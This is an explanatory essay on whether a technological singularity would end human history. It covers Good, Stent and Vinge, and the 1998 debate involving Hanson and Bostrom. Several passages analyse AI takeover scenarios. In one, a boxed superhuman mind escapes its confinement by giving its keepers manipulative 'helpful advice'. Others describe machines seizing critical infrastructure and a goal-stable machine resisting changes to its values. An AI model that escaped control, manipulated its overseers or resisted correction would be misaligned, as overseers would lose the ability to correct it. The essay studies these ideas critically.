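# Whether the technological singularity would be the end of history, and what people would still decide after it

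## What the singularity is, and what it could mean for history to end

The technological singularity is the supposed point at which machines more intelligent than people take over the improvement of technology, so that change becomes too fast or too strange for people to follow. A superintelligence is a system that far surpasses the best human minds in practically every intellectual task, from physics to diplomacy. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. A superintelligence might come from an intelligence explosion, in which people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, that machine designs a better one, and so on, with people contributing less at each round. The statistician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, and the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that it would end the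 human era.

Authors define the singularity differently. The computer scientist Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, defines it as the moment when people build a machine that can redesign itself and whose intelligence then grows exponentially. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reserves "singularity" for infinite change in a finite time, and calls a merely rapid rise far beyond the human level an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks the idea is poorly supported and divides it into three parts: a quantity that grows (intelligence), growth that accelerates, and a resulting break in human history. The growth would have to be enormous. Thorstad cites David Chalmers, a philosopher more friendly to the idea, who discusses a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a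 mouse. But a "break in history" can mean several things, and the speed of the machines' growth does not determine which.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no well-behaved value. Exponential growth never leads to one. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows by 2% a year reaches about 2.7 after 50 years and roughly a thousand after 350. It keeps doubling every 35 years, but it is still finite on any given date.

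Now let the growth rate rise with the size of the thing that grows. Start again at 1 and at 2% a year, but make the rate 4% by the time the quantity has doubled and 8% by the time it has quadrupled. The formula, with t in years, is

x(t) = 1 / (1 − 0.02t)

and the two kinds of growth soon part company:

| Year | Steady 2% a year | Rate rises with size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 |
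| 37.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 49 | 2.6 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.7 | no value |
| 60 | 3.3 | −5 |

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit before year 50. At year 50 the formula requires dividing 1 by 0. Mathematicians call this kind of growth hyperbolic.

To explain why machine intelligence would grow like that, Hutter quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next two years of work take them one calendar year, the next six months, and the next three months. However many doublings there are, the total time never exceeds four years.

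Walsh uses the same arithmetic to argue the opposite. If each generation of a self-improving system gains only half as much as the last (a half, then a quarter, then an eighth), the system improves without end but never reaches double its starting intelligence. So self-improvement by itself proves neither case. The outcome depends on whether each improvement brings the next one sooner or makes it smaller. That depends on how research works, which no formula can determine.

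Walsh also points out that many believers in a technological singularity claim only exponential growth, which has no mathematical singularity. Whether growth is exponential also depends on how intelligence is measured, since the same curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Others claim that intelligence would reach infinity in a finite time. Thorstad works through a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

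By year 50, the formula no longer describes its subject. In the last row of the table, ten years after the singular date, it gives minus five, but a town can't have minus five inhabitants. If a town's population had been following the curve, some shortage or change of habit would have made it diverge well before year 50.

A well-known example is the hyperbolic curve that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in *Science* in November 1960. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population over two thousand years, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, but to follow the curve it would have had to double every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. When 13 November 2026 passed recently, the world population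 was a little over eight billion.

The curve gave fairly accurate figures for some thirty years. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes a historian who says it began to fail around 1993. The exact day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), and the paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way. The rest of that margin makes no practical difference, because the global birth rate is roughly half its 1960 level. People chose to have fewer children, which the equation did not allow for. The equation reached infinity at the predicted date, so real growth had to depart from it before then, and von Foerster seems to have expected this. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reads the 1960 paper as tongue-in-cheek, and as an argument that social, biological or ecological limits would slow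 the growth.

Thorstad uses the population story to warn against projecting steep curves forward, and the warning is a good one. The formula's failure shows that the growth must change character at some point, but not that it must do so early. Hutter accepts that physics probably rules out a singularity in the strict sense, but adds that present computers are very far from the physical limits. Growth that continued to those limits could turn the whole planet into computing machinery, which Hutter considers close enough to a singularity.

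### The singularity and the event horizon of a black hole

Many popular accounts borrow the word from astronomy instead, and they tend to run together two different parts of a black hole.

NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy* places the singularity proper at the very centre of a black hole, where, according to general relativity, gravity crushes matter to infinite density. A traveller who got there would "run out of world", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), meaning that her path through space and time would stop. Many physicists suspect that the singularity reflects a flaw in the theory rather than a feature of the world. In Newton's theory, the gravitational potential of a point-like particle also becomes infinite at zero distance, and no one takes that infinity for a fact about nature. Other physicists think that the singularities of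 general relativity may be real, and NASA leaves the matter open.

The other part is the event horizon, a surface surrounding the centre. Nothing that crosses it can come back, and no one outside can learn what happens inside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article illustrates this with a woman who falls in while flashing a light at every tick of her watch. Observers at a safe distance receive the flashes at longer and longer intervals, and to them she seems to freeze just above the surface. To her, the watch ticks as before, and she could not detect the crossing by any measurement made on the spot.

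A singularity and an event horizon suggest very different futures. Events stop at a singularity but continue beyond an event horizon, where people outside can't see them and anyone who has entered can't return. In his online book The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly uses "singularity" for a point beyond which no information about a falling object can escape, which describes an event horizon. *What is a singularity?* (2014), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, collects similar passages and responds to them with "Ouch" and "Aargh".

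Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose books made the idea popular, wrote in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006) that the singularity metaphor refers "not to a point of infinity" but to the event horizon, past which it is difficult, though not impossible, to see. The epilogue of his earlier book, *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), uses the same comparison. On this reading, the singularity limits what people living before it can know about life after it, but does not end anything.

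Such a limit also depends on the observer. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, published an essay in which the world stays comprehensible only to those near the leading edge of technology. Hutter goes much further and imagines a society of software minds running on ever faster computers while ordinary people watch from outside. For a while the outsiders can record events and study them in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Eventually they see only a physical process that they no longer recognise as intelligent. The minds inside still have inventions, fashions and art, all of which feel real to them, so their history continues even though outsiders can no longer understand it.

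### Four things that "the end" could mean

When someone calls the singularity an end point, then, it makes sense to ask what is supposed to end. Writers on the subject use the phrase in at least four senses. (Francis Fukuyama's "end of history", a thesis about forms of government, is a further sense from outside this debate.)

**Extinction** means that humanity dies out. This need not stop progress or come as a surprise. Suppose people choose to have fewer and fewer children over several centuries, and the last of them leave behind research machines governed by a charter they wrote. Demographers would see the end coming generations ahead, discoveries would continue, and the machines would still carry out human decisions, much as an executor carries out a will. It can also be unclear whether extinction has happened. Thorstad mentions a hopeful scenario, taken from Chalmers, in which machines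 copy every living person into a digital simulation, and whether humanity survives that depends on what counts as humanity.

**The end of progress** would mean that knowledge, technology and ways of living no longer improve, because nothing is left to achieve or because nobody can achieve what is left. For example, doctors might be able to cure everything curable, and engineers might have built every useful machine that physics permits. People would still settle their own affairs, hold elections and move between the available ways of life. They could also predict what was coming, because the next century would look much like this one.

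History could end through a **loss of authorship**, in which events continue but people no longer make the decisions that determine them. Suppose a machine government publishes its plans a hundred years ahead and keeps to them. Its subjects live long lives, and science advances faster than ever. They can look up what will happen in their grandchildren's time, but they have no say in it.

**The loss of foresight.** Events continue, but nobody can predict much about them. Every observer has a prediction horizon, a date beyond which he can say little of use about the future, and in this sense of the word the singularity brings that date very close. Limited foresight by itself is an old condition. A merchant in 1800 could not have foreseen antibiotics, nuclear weapons or the internet. Humanity still survived and made a great deal of progress, and its own decisions were responsible for what followed,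 good and bad.

Some of these would arrive together, and extinction in particular would nearly always end authorship too. But anyone who argues from one to another has to show why it follows. Showing that a superintelligence would be hard to predict does not show that people would stop deciding things, and a machine that decided everything might be perfectly predictable. Thorstad, summarising Bostrom, writes of machines with the power to make humanity "extinct, impotent or irrelevant" at will. Only extinction means a world without people, since everyone may still be alive if humanity is impotent or irrelevant.

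### How people could lose the decisions

Extinction would require something that kills everyone, while the loss of authorship would require a takeover, in which AI systems come to make the decisions that settle humanity's future. AI systems could seize that power, or people could hand it over deliberately or delegate it gradually.

In a seizure, the systems take control against people's will. They could use violence, but controlling something people cannot do without, such as the power supply or the payment system, would be enough. Hutter describes a version without declared hostility, in which computers take up more and more of the available matter and people have to compete with them for resources. As the weaker party, people could probably only flee until the expansion overtook them.

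In a deliberate handover, people knowingly give control away. For example, all nuclear states might sign a treaty that places their arsenals under one AI system and renounces the right to take them back. The treaty would have a date, a text, and a list of those who voted for it. Those people would have made at least one more historic decision, and they could attach conditions to it, so a handover may preserve some human authorship through its terms.

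Gradual delegation happens without a vote or a particular date. For example, a city's transport office might start using a system that proposes timetables, which the staff check. The proposals are good, and after some years the staff sign them unread. The people who know how to draw up a timetable retire and are not replaced. Each step is sensible and would be easy to undo at the time, but after twenty years the office cannot run the buses without the system. If the same thing happens in ministries, banks and courts, the result is a takeover that nobody chose. Hutter sketches a bodily equivalent, in which a person keeps adding computing power to his brain until the artificial part does nearly all the thinking and the biological part is no longer needed.

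The routes require very different capabilities from the machines. To seize control, a system must be able to beat people who are trying to stop it, so superintelligence matters most on that route. Delegation requires only that the system be somewhat cheaper or better than the staff at each task, so it could be completed without an intelligence explosion. It is also the hardest of the three to notice because, as for the woman with the watch, no single moment differs from the one before. Hutter suspects that a singularity may already be unavoidable because technology and market forces are politically so hard to resist. He compares the situation to that of a spaceship near an event horizon that could in principle still escape but whose engines are too weak.

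## 1958 to 1993: how the singularity came to be called the end of the human era

The word "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary. After the mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote an account of his life and work for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalls a conversation about how technology and human ways of life were changing faster and faster. The change seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

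The qualification "as we know them" means that human affairs would become unrecognisable, not that they would stop, and this has happened before. When farmers ploughed up hunting grounds, for example, the hunters could not continue their affairs as they had known them. The evidence for the remark is thin. Ulam gives no date for the conversation, puts none of it in quotation marks and does not make clear which of the two men said what. In a letter of December 1957, he told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that the first draft of the article was "written in haste" and still uncorrected.

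Both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a technical term. The curve 1 / (1 − 0.02t) from the last section has a milder kind of singularity, called a pole. Close to year 50, its value is always enormous, whether positive or negative. Near an essential singularity, the value may be large or small. The usual example is e^(1/x) near x = 0, which is about 22,000 at x = 0.1 and about 0.00005 at x = −0.1. If x can also be a complex number, the function comes arbitrarily close to every value, however near to zero you stay. So if Ulam chose the adjective with care, he meant a future that no extrapolation can settle, rather than infinite growth. He may also just have liked the phrase. Elsewhere in the obituary he describes von Neumann's political forecasts as "a sort of analytic continuation", after the method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. By Ulam's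 account, these forecasts were mostly right about the Second World War, but wrong about the further calamity that von Neumann expected almost immediately afterward.

Just before the famous sentence, Ulam reports that von Neumann had a different worry. He feared that people might one day lose interest in science and turn entirely to other things, which would end progress without any acceleration.

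Neither worry involves a superhuman machine. When Vernor Vinge quoted the conversation 35 years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he commented that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity is superhuman intelligence, an idea he took from I. J. Good.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good gave talks on the idea in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his own note, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reprints. He published it in 1965 as *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. The central argument has five steps:

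1. An ultraintelligent machine, by definition, far surpasses any human being, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. So people need never invent anything again after the first such machine, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

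The third step doesn't follow from the first two, which establish only that the machine would beat any single engineer at design. No single engineer will have built it. If two thousand people worked on it for twenty years, a machine that outdoes each of them might still need a long time to improve on what they did together. Running many copies of the machine would probably close the gap, but the argument then depends on how many copies its owners can afford. The fourth step assumes that the gains will continue. Walsh's example of a system whose improvements halve each time shows that they may not, so "unquestionably" is too strong.

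In the fifth step, Good claims only that people won't need to invent things, not that they will be unable to. He also attaches a strange condition, that people learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. They must therefore be able to trust its advice before they have any means of controlling it. If it isn't docile, they need at least one more invention, a way to control it, and they must invent that without the machine's help. Quotations often omit the condition, which is the second half of Good's sentence. For instance, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* puts a full stop after "need ever make".

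Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He did not present the machine as the end of the human era. In a line quoted on a Roanoke College course page, he expected such machines to make "useful political and economic suggestions", which people could still reject. In a 1959 lecture, he had said that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, and that it was important to give them the aim of serving people. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000.

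### Stent's golden age

Four years after Good's paper, the Berkeley molecular biologist Gunther Stent published *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress*. He thought that his own science had solved its great problem and become respectable and dull, and he saw the hippies outside his laboratory as the people of the future. Two Caltech scientists set out his reasons in side-by-side reviews under the book's title (Dickerson and Delbruck, 1970).

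One of Stent's arguments that progress will end is psychological. People who grow up in want and danger need power over events to survive, so they develop a strong will to get it. Stent called this type "Faustian man". Faustian people build industries and cure diseases, so their children grow up safe. These children acquire less of the will to power and pass on less of it to their own children. Progress therefore weakens the motive that drives it, and faster progress ends sooner. Stent thought that the decline had begun in the nineteenth century and that progress would reach its limit within a few decades.

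His other reasons concern the arts and sciences themselves. Artists had loosened the rules of style for centuries, until none were left. Chemistry and biology have finite subjects and would soon run out of deep problems. Physics has no such limit, but its experiments cost more and more, and physicists are less and less clear about what they are trying to find out. Mathematics is also endless, but the human brain may not have evolved to handle the mathematics of the future. On consciousness, Miles (in *Reviews*, a column of the journal *Zygon*) quotes Stent's suspicion that the brain may be unable to explain itself.

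Stent called what comes next the road to Polynesia. A minority that still has some will to power keeps the machinery running. People in the middle mostly have no work. They still tell the real from the illusory and take an interest in the world, but look for satisfaction in the pleasures of the senses. People at the far end hardly distinguish the real from the imagined beyond what they need to stay alive. In the terms of the last section, this is an end of progress without extinction. It may not even be a loss of authorship, because these people stop wanting to make decisions without anyone taking the decisions away from them.

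Delbruck thought that Stent argued much of this persuasively, but Dickerson disagreed and raised a good objection. People have been through one earlier change on this scale, when they took up farming around 9000 BC. Dickerson imagines a scholar of hunting at that time who sees his neighbours pen up their prey and slaughter it without danger, and concludes that the will to hunt is dying and idleness will follow. Some farmers probably did spend their spare time idly. But the surplus food supported full-time craftsmen, who gave rise to towns and writing, which the scholar could not have imagined wanting. Dickerson also complains that Stent is inconsistent, claiming that chemistry is finished because its subject is finite and that physics is finished because its subject is infinite.

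According to Vinge, Stent acknowledges on page 137 that the development of transhuman intelligence would be enough to break his projections. It would remove some of Stent's reasons for them, since a machine need not have a brain that evolution shaped for other purposes, and it doesn't get its motives from an anxious childhood. Other reasons would still apply. If there is a limit to what can be discovered in chemistry, a superhuman chemist would only reach it sooner.

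### Vinge's four routes and his date

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, wrote about the subject in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In March 1993 he presented the full essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In its summary he predicts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and adds, "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

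The human era could end without anyone dying, just as the age of sail ended but sailing boats remain. Vinge begins the essay itself with a milder claim, that the change will be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth, and much of his argument supports only this claim.

He sees four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Someone may build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
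- A large computer network may "wake up", together with its users.
- The link between a person and a computer may become so close that the user counts as superhuman.
- Biologists may find ways to improve the human brain.

On three of the four routes, the superhuman being consists at least partly of people. If it is a surgeon with an implant, or several thousand engineers who think together over a network, then human beings have changed but are still in charge. Vinge calls this approach intelligence amplification. He thinks it is probably easier than building a mind from nothing, because in people the hardest problems are already solved. His suggestions range from mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments to implants for stroke patients, who would benefit greatly from even 100 bits per second. He had hoped to find that amplification was also safer, but admits that he did not.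 One reader of his draft pointed out that it could create "a rather sinister elite". People evolved through a long history of deadly competition, and a machine built from scratch might be kinder. Everyone outside the elite could lose control of their future as completely under amplified rulers as under a machine.

Vinge based the date on computer hardware, which had been improving steadily for decades and on which at least the first three routes depend. The writer Charles Platt had teased AI enthusiasts for spending the past thirty years promising a breakthrough within thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if a greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He said only that the human era would end "shortly after" that. The window has four years left, and some people now say that such an intelligence has already been created.

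### The comparisons with animals

Vinge explains why the human era would end "shortly after" superhuman intelligence is created. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each variation by whether it survives. People can test ideas in their heads, as when someone unsure whether ice will hold imagines falling through and stays off it. They can therefore solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thinks machines that ran such tests faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond the lower animals. Progress would then include creating even more intelligent beings, at shorter and shorter intervals. Vinge says he can offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two, or even a day or two, after the first superhuman intelligence appears.

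This comparison supports "transformed" well and "ended" much less well. Natural selection did not stop when people arrived, and robins still raise their young as they did before. Animals lost any influence over the large events that affect them, such as the draining of a marsh. If people stood in the same relation to machines, they would go on living their lives but no longer direct the course of history. Greater speed alone would not put machines in that position. They would also need goals that conflict with people's goals, and the power to achieve them.

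Good had pictured a useful machine. Vinge answers with a second comparison, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Greater intelligence does not make anyone obedient, but rabbits did not design human beings and had no chance to choose what people would care about. The builders of a machine do have some chance to choose what it cares about, and Vinge relies on this later in the essay.

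Vinge was most confident about the loss of foresight. He reports that writers of realistic science fiction were running into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once needed to look millions of years ahead to find something they could not imagine, but now they could not describe even an empire of a few planets without superhuman characters. The difficulty of writing a plausible hero more intelligent than the novelist doesn't prove that nobody could predict anything about such a being, and critics pressed Vinge on this in 1998.

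Vinge's wording also became stronger between versions of the essay. In the symposium text, the change would throw away all the previous rules "from the human point of view". *Technological Singularity*, a shorter version, drops that qualification, and the change throws away "all the human rules".

### No singularity, no progress

Vinge expected progress to end if the singularity did *not* come, though people who call the singularity the end of progress often have him in mind.

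He takes the possibility seriously. In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. The participants agreed that minds need not be biological, but disagreed about how much computing power a brain has. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most thought machines would match it in ten to forty years. Others suspected that a single nerve cell does far more computing than generally believed. If so, the hardware of 1992 might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

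Vinge reasoned that if the last group was right, the curves would flatten in the early 2000s. Each generation of chips is harder to design than the one before, and people eventually can't keep up unless machines take over the design work. They would have very powerful computers, but none would ever wake up. Vinge writes that this would probably look like a golden age, "and it would also be an end of progress". He compares it to the future Stent predicted. Elsewhere he describes progress without superhuman minds as a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorb.

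Vinge thought that either human intelligence would remain the highest there is, and progress would stop at the limit of what people can manage, or progress would continue under something more intelligent, which would end the human era. In his best case, the result is a golden age that still has progress, which he describes as leaping over "Stent's barrier".

The argument is weaker for the case in which no machine wakes up. A slowdown in chip improvement would not by itself stop medicine, law or the study of history, and Dickerson's reply to Stent also applies here. People who see one kind of improvement slow down are bad at guessing what others will take up next.

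### Why Vinge thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argues that work would continue even if every government in the world understood the danger and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that forbade the next advance would only ensure that another country got it first.

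If a superhuman machine is nobody's tool, the country that builds it gains no advantage from it, and a frightened government has every reason to stop short. This weakens the argument that competition would defeat a ban, but another of Vinge's points can repair it. He says the decisive event will probably surprise even the researchers, who thought that they "were just tweaking some parameters". So each step before the last brings a real advantage, and nobody can tell which step is the last. This is a good reason to expect that a ban would be hard to keep, but it does not show that a ban must fail. Governments might agree to stop well short of the danger if each could check on the others, and Vinge does not consider inspection. Even if he is right, competition explains only why the superhuman being arrives, not what it does to people afterwards.

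The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed building the machine but keeping it confined, and examining its results before using them. To show how this could fail, Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years of the prisoner's thinking would take about five minutes outside. Vinge argues that over some years the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

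Vinge calls such a prisoner weakly superhuman. The prisoner thinks like a person, only faster, and would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time (three weeks would be more than 57,000 years to him). A strongly superhuman mind would be a different kind of mind. Vinge finds it hard to say exactly what that is, but suggests it would differ from a sped-up person as a person differs from a sped-up dog. If its mind ran fast enough, a dog could live through a thousand years in an afternoon and still gain no human insight.

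The escape story needs only the weak kind. The prisoner's speed gives him more time to prepare his advice, but his masters can still study it for a month or a year before they act on it. They lose if they hurry, and Vinge would say that they will, since a rival may have a prisoner of his own. He makes the same point about building rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable than one without them, and competitors would prefer the more capable machine.

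This argument comes closer than anything else in the essay to supporting "ended", in the sense that people stop making the decisions that matter. But it assumes competition throughout, and a careful builder without rivals could keep the rules, the lock and the month of study.

### Initial conditions and the Meta-Golden Rule

Vinge argues that nobody can prevent the singularity, but that people can still influence how it happens. "We are the initiators", he writes, adding that even the largest avalanche starts with something small. People are free to establish "initial conditions" that make events less hostile than they might otherwise be.

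This leaves people some influence after the human era, since the machines would be working out a future that people had started in a certain direction. Vinge adds that the right push may be hard to identify. If the future really lies behind an opaque wall, it is hard to see how anyone could choose a push for its results. To use their freedom to set the initial conditions deliberately, people would have to foresee something of what a superhuman being will do.

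Vinge calls extinction "one possibility" and doesn't argue that it is likely. He thinks it may not be the most frightening one. In a world of superhuman minds, minds of about human ability would be useful as components of machines or of larger minds, and these might be the closest thing to human beings left. Some might only process signals, while others might be quite like people, but so devoted to a single task that a doctor today would treat their devotion as an illness.

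Vinge counters this with a rule he remembers as Good's, although he could not find where Good had stated it: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He calls it the Meta-Golden Rule and reports that most of his friends don't believe in it. The ordinary golden rule works between equals because a neighbour who gets help today can return it tomorrow. A dog can't return a favour on anything like the same scale, and the superior being whose kindness you hope for is not the one you were kind to and may never hear of it. This is why Vinge finds the benefit of following the rule so hard to put into words. He suggests that if people managed to follow it anyway, their success would be some evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. This is a fair but modest point, since one species that was kind without reward would show that such kindness can happen, but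 machines with a very different origin might still not be kind.

### Why the kindest outcome is still strange

Vinge then supposes that people get the most they could ask for. Humans become their own successors and live as long as they like, and those who prefer not to change are treated kindly.

Even here Vinge sees problems, starting with the long lives. He argues that a mind that never grows cannot meaningfully live forever, because within a few millennia it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. A brain has more possible states than it could run through in the life of the universe, so it wouldn't have to repeat itself that soon. But he may well be right that life would feel repetitive, and someone who has had every conversation they can enjoy has some reason to want a larger mind. Vinge concludes that the mind must grow, but he asks what fellow-feeling a vastly larger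 mind could have with the person it used to be. The later being would still have everything the earlier one had, but so much more that its original self might matter to it about as much as one afternoon at age four matters to an adult.

It would also become less clear where one self ends and another begins. People are separate partly because talking is slow and nobody can put a whole memory into another person's head. Strongly superhuman minds could exchange thoughts much faster, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. Two of them might merge for a year to design a bridge, then separate, each with all the memories of that year. It would be unclear whom to blame if the bridge fell down, or who had to keep a promise that one of them made during the year. Vinge thinks that our idea of good and evil assumes isolated, unchanging minds with limited communication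 between them, and that it would not fit such beings, though he expects some kind of ethics to apply to them.

This is the deepest change in the essay, and he says it troubles him more than humanity's loss of its central place. Yet he describes it as a transformation, like new life growing little by little out of old, and writes that knowledge, memory and thought "need never be lost". Whether a person survives such growth is an old problem about personal identity, and faster thinking doesn't settle it. The kind of self that can sign a treaty and answer for it twenty years later would end, and most of what people call history consists of the acts of such selves.

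People who refuse to change would keep that kind of self. Vinge hopes they would be treated gently, perhaps even given "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves", in which case they would live comfortably but wrongly believe they were in charge.

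## From 1998: whether people could predict or steer a superintelligence's decisions

Vinge's advice to set good initial conditions depends on some foresight, and in 1998, five years after his essay, some of his readers argued about how much of it people could have. The economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, because he found that conversations about it wandered too much to examine it properly. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered all of them. They then argued for two weeks in September with anyone who wanted to join, on the email list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for longer lives, enhanced minds and other radical technology.

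Vinge noticed that his earlier audiences had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a person, while Hanson's commentators objected most often to Vinge's claim that people could know nothing about the world after the singularity.

### Three claims under one name

Bostrom complained that people used "singularity" for at least three things, which he called Verticality (extremely fast technological progress), Superintelligence (the creation of a superintelligence) and Unpredictability (a future that nobody could know much about beforehand). These need not occur together. A superintelligence that had to wait years for each telescope to be built and each clinical trial to finish might change the world quite slowly. Bostrom's own example of fast progress without a superintelligence is molecular manufacturing, machinery that can assemble almost anything from molecules.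 He expected it to speed up technology a great deal, but people would still need years to design the complicated things it could make.

Unpredictability means that people know little about the world after the singularity and cannot find out more. If that were true, Bostrom argued, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, because nobody could tell how any present action would affect the world afterwards. They would be like someone choosing between two doors who can learn nothing about what is behind either.

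Refusing to open either door makes sense only if you think that what lies behind them is probably worse than the corridor, which is already a prediction. Bostrom's argument means that Vinge could not consistently call the future wholly unknowable and also ask people to prepare for it. It does not prove that the future is knowable, since the discouraging possibility that it is unknowable may simply be true.

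Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, pointed out that an event can be predictable without being certain. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very probable. Predicting means giving some futures a higher probability than others, and a good way to start is to rule some out. Relativity makes it very unlikely that any machine will send signals faster than light. In 1982, two groups of researchers found that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have also proved that no computer, quantum or otherwise, can solve certain problems efficiently.

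People can learn from these limits what a machine can't do, but very little about what it will choose to do. For example, the speed of light wouldn't stop a machine from being a tyrant. Nielsen admitted that he was not sure anyone could say much about how political and economic institutions would develop.

### Bostrom's track hypothesis

Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This is a reasonable guess, because most goals are easier to achieve with more matter and energy, though a machine whose only goal was to keep one village as it was in 1950 would have less reason to expand. If several independent machines competed with one another, Bostrom thought that people could predict some of their behaviour using ordinary economic reasoning.

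Bostrom's boldest suggestion, the track hypothesis, is that the values of the people who create a superintelligence predict what it will do with the world. Its creators could influence what it values, and its advanced technology would give it great power to make the world fit those values. He also argued that it would not change its most fundamental values. The world would therefore tend towards the state that best fulfils them. Bostrom called such a state an attractor, and the course of events that leads to it a track. A forecaster would need only a short list of the values that influential people are likely to hold when the first superintelligence appears, with each value corresponding to one possible long-run future.

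Bostrom used park benches to illustrate the range of values a superintelligence could have. He thought one could plausibly want only to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. His only reservation was that it is hard to imagine why anybody would build such a machine. If somebody did, a forecaster who knew about the builder's passion for benches could predict the general character of the next billion years, but not what the benches would look like.

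Bostrom admitted that people might not learn much even from knowing the right value. If a superintelligence's goal were to maximise pleasure, people would still have to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, and nobody today can imagine what it would be like to live in that world. He accepted that superhuman minds could be incomprehensible in this sense but still predictable in many others.

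The step about stable values is stronger than it may look. Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent being to rebel and choose a worthier purpose, but Bostrom replied that the tendency to rebel is at most a fact about human psychology, which a machine need not share. A machine with settled goals would also have a reason to protect them, because it would judge any change by the goals it has now. In the same way, someone who loves his children would refuse a pill that made him stop loving them. But a machine trained on examples might have a jumble of habits instead of settled goals, and then this reason would not apply.

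Bostrom says his hypothesis also depends on the builders making no serious mistake. If they do make one, the machine may pursue something that none of them wanted, and studying their values will lead to the wrong prediction. Even without a mistake, few people value a single thing that a machine could maximise. A programmer may care about honesty, her children and a quiet street without knowing how much of one she would give up for another. And if two hundred programmers work for a company that answers to its shareholders and a government, it is not obvious whose values count as the creators'. Bostrom's hypothesis turns a question about superhuman minds into questions about engineering and how organisations make decisions, which people can at least investigate.

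If the hypothesis is right, the singularity would make the far future easier to predict, rather than hide it behind an opaque wall, because everything would converge on one state. The builders would make a single decision about the future that bound everyone born later. This would be a severe case of lock-in, in which some values become fixed for a very long time and nobody can revise them.

### Why a goldfish understands so little

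Vinge had also suggested that superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Hanson thinks that understanding depends on whether a mind has crossed a threshold to general language, rather than on how far it ranks below the mind it is trying to understand. Modern theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a very wide range of claims. Animals have impressive skills but are very limited in abstracting from their experience or telling one another about it. Humans crossed the threshold when they acquired general language, perhaps to keep track of who said what about whom in large tribes. Goldfish never crossed it, so their inability to understand people is not evidence that people would be unable to understand superhuman minds, which would also be past the threshold.

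Computers give this some support, because even a very stupid program can follow almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. Damien Sullivan, another of the commentators, made the same point about hardware. A computer with 4 kilobytes of memory is slower than one with 16 megabytes and runs out of room sooner, but both are computers in a way that a wristwatch isn't. Sullivan thought people could understand whatever a superior mind does, "given time and data".

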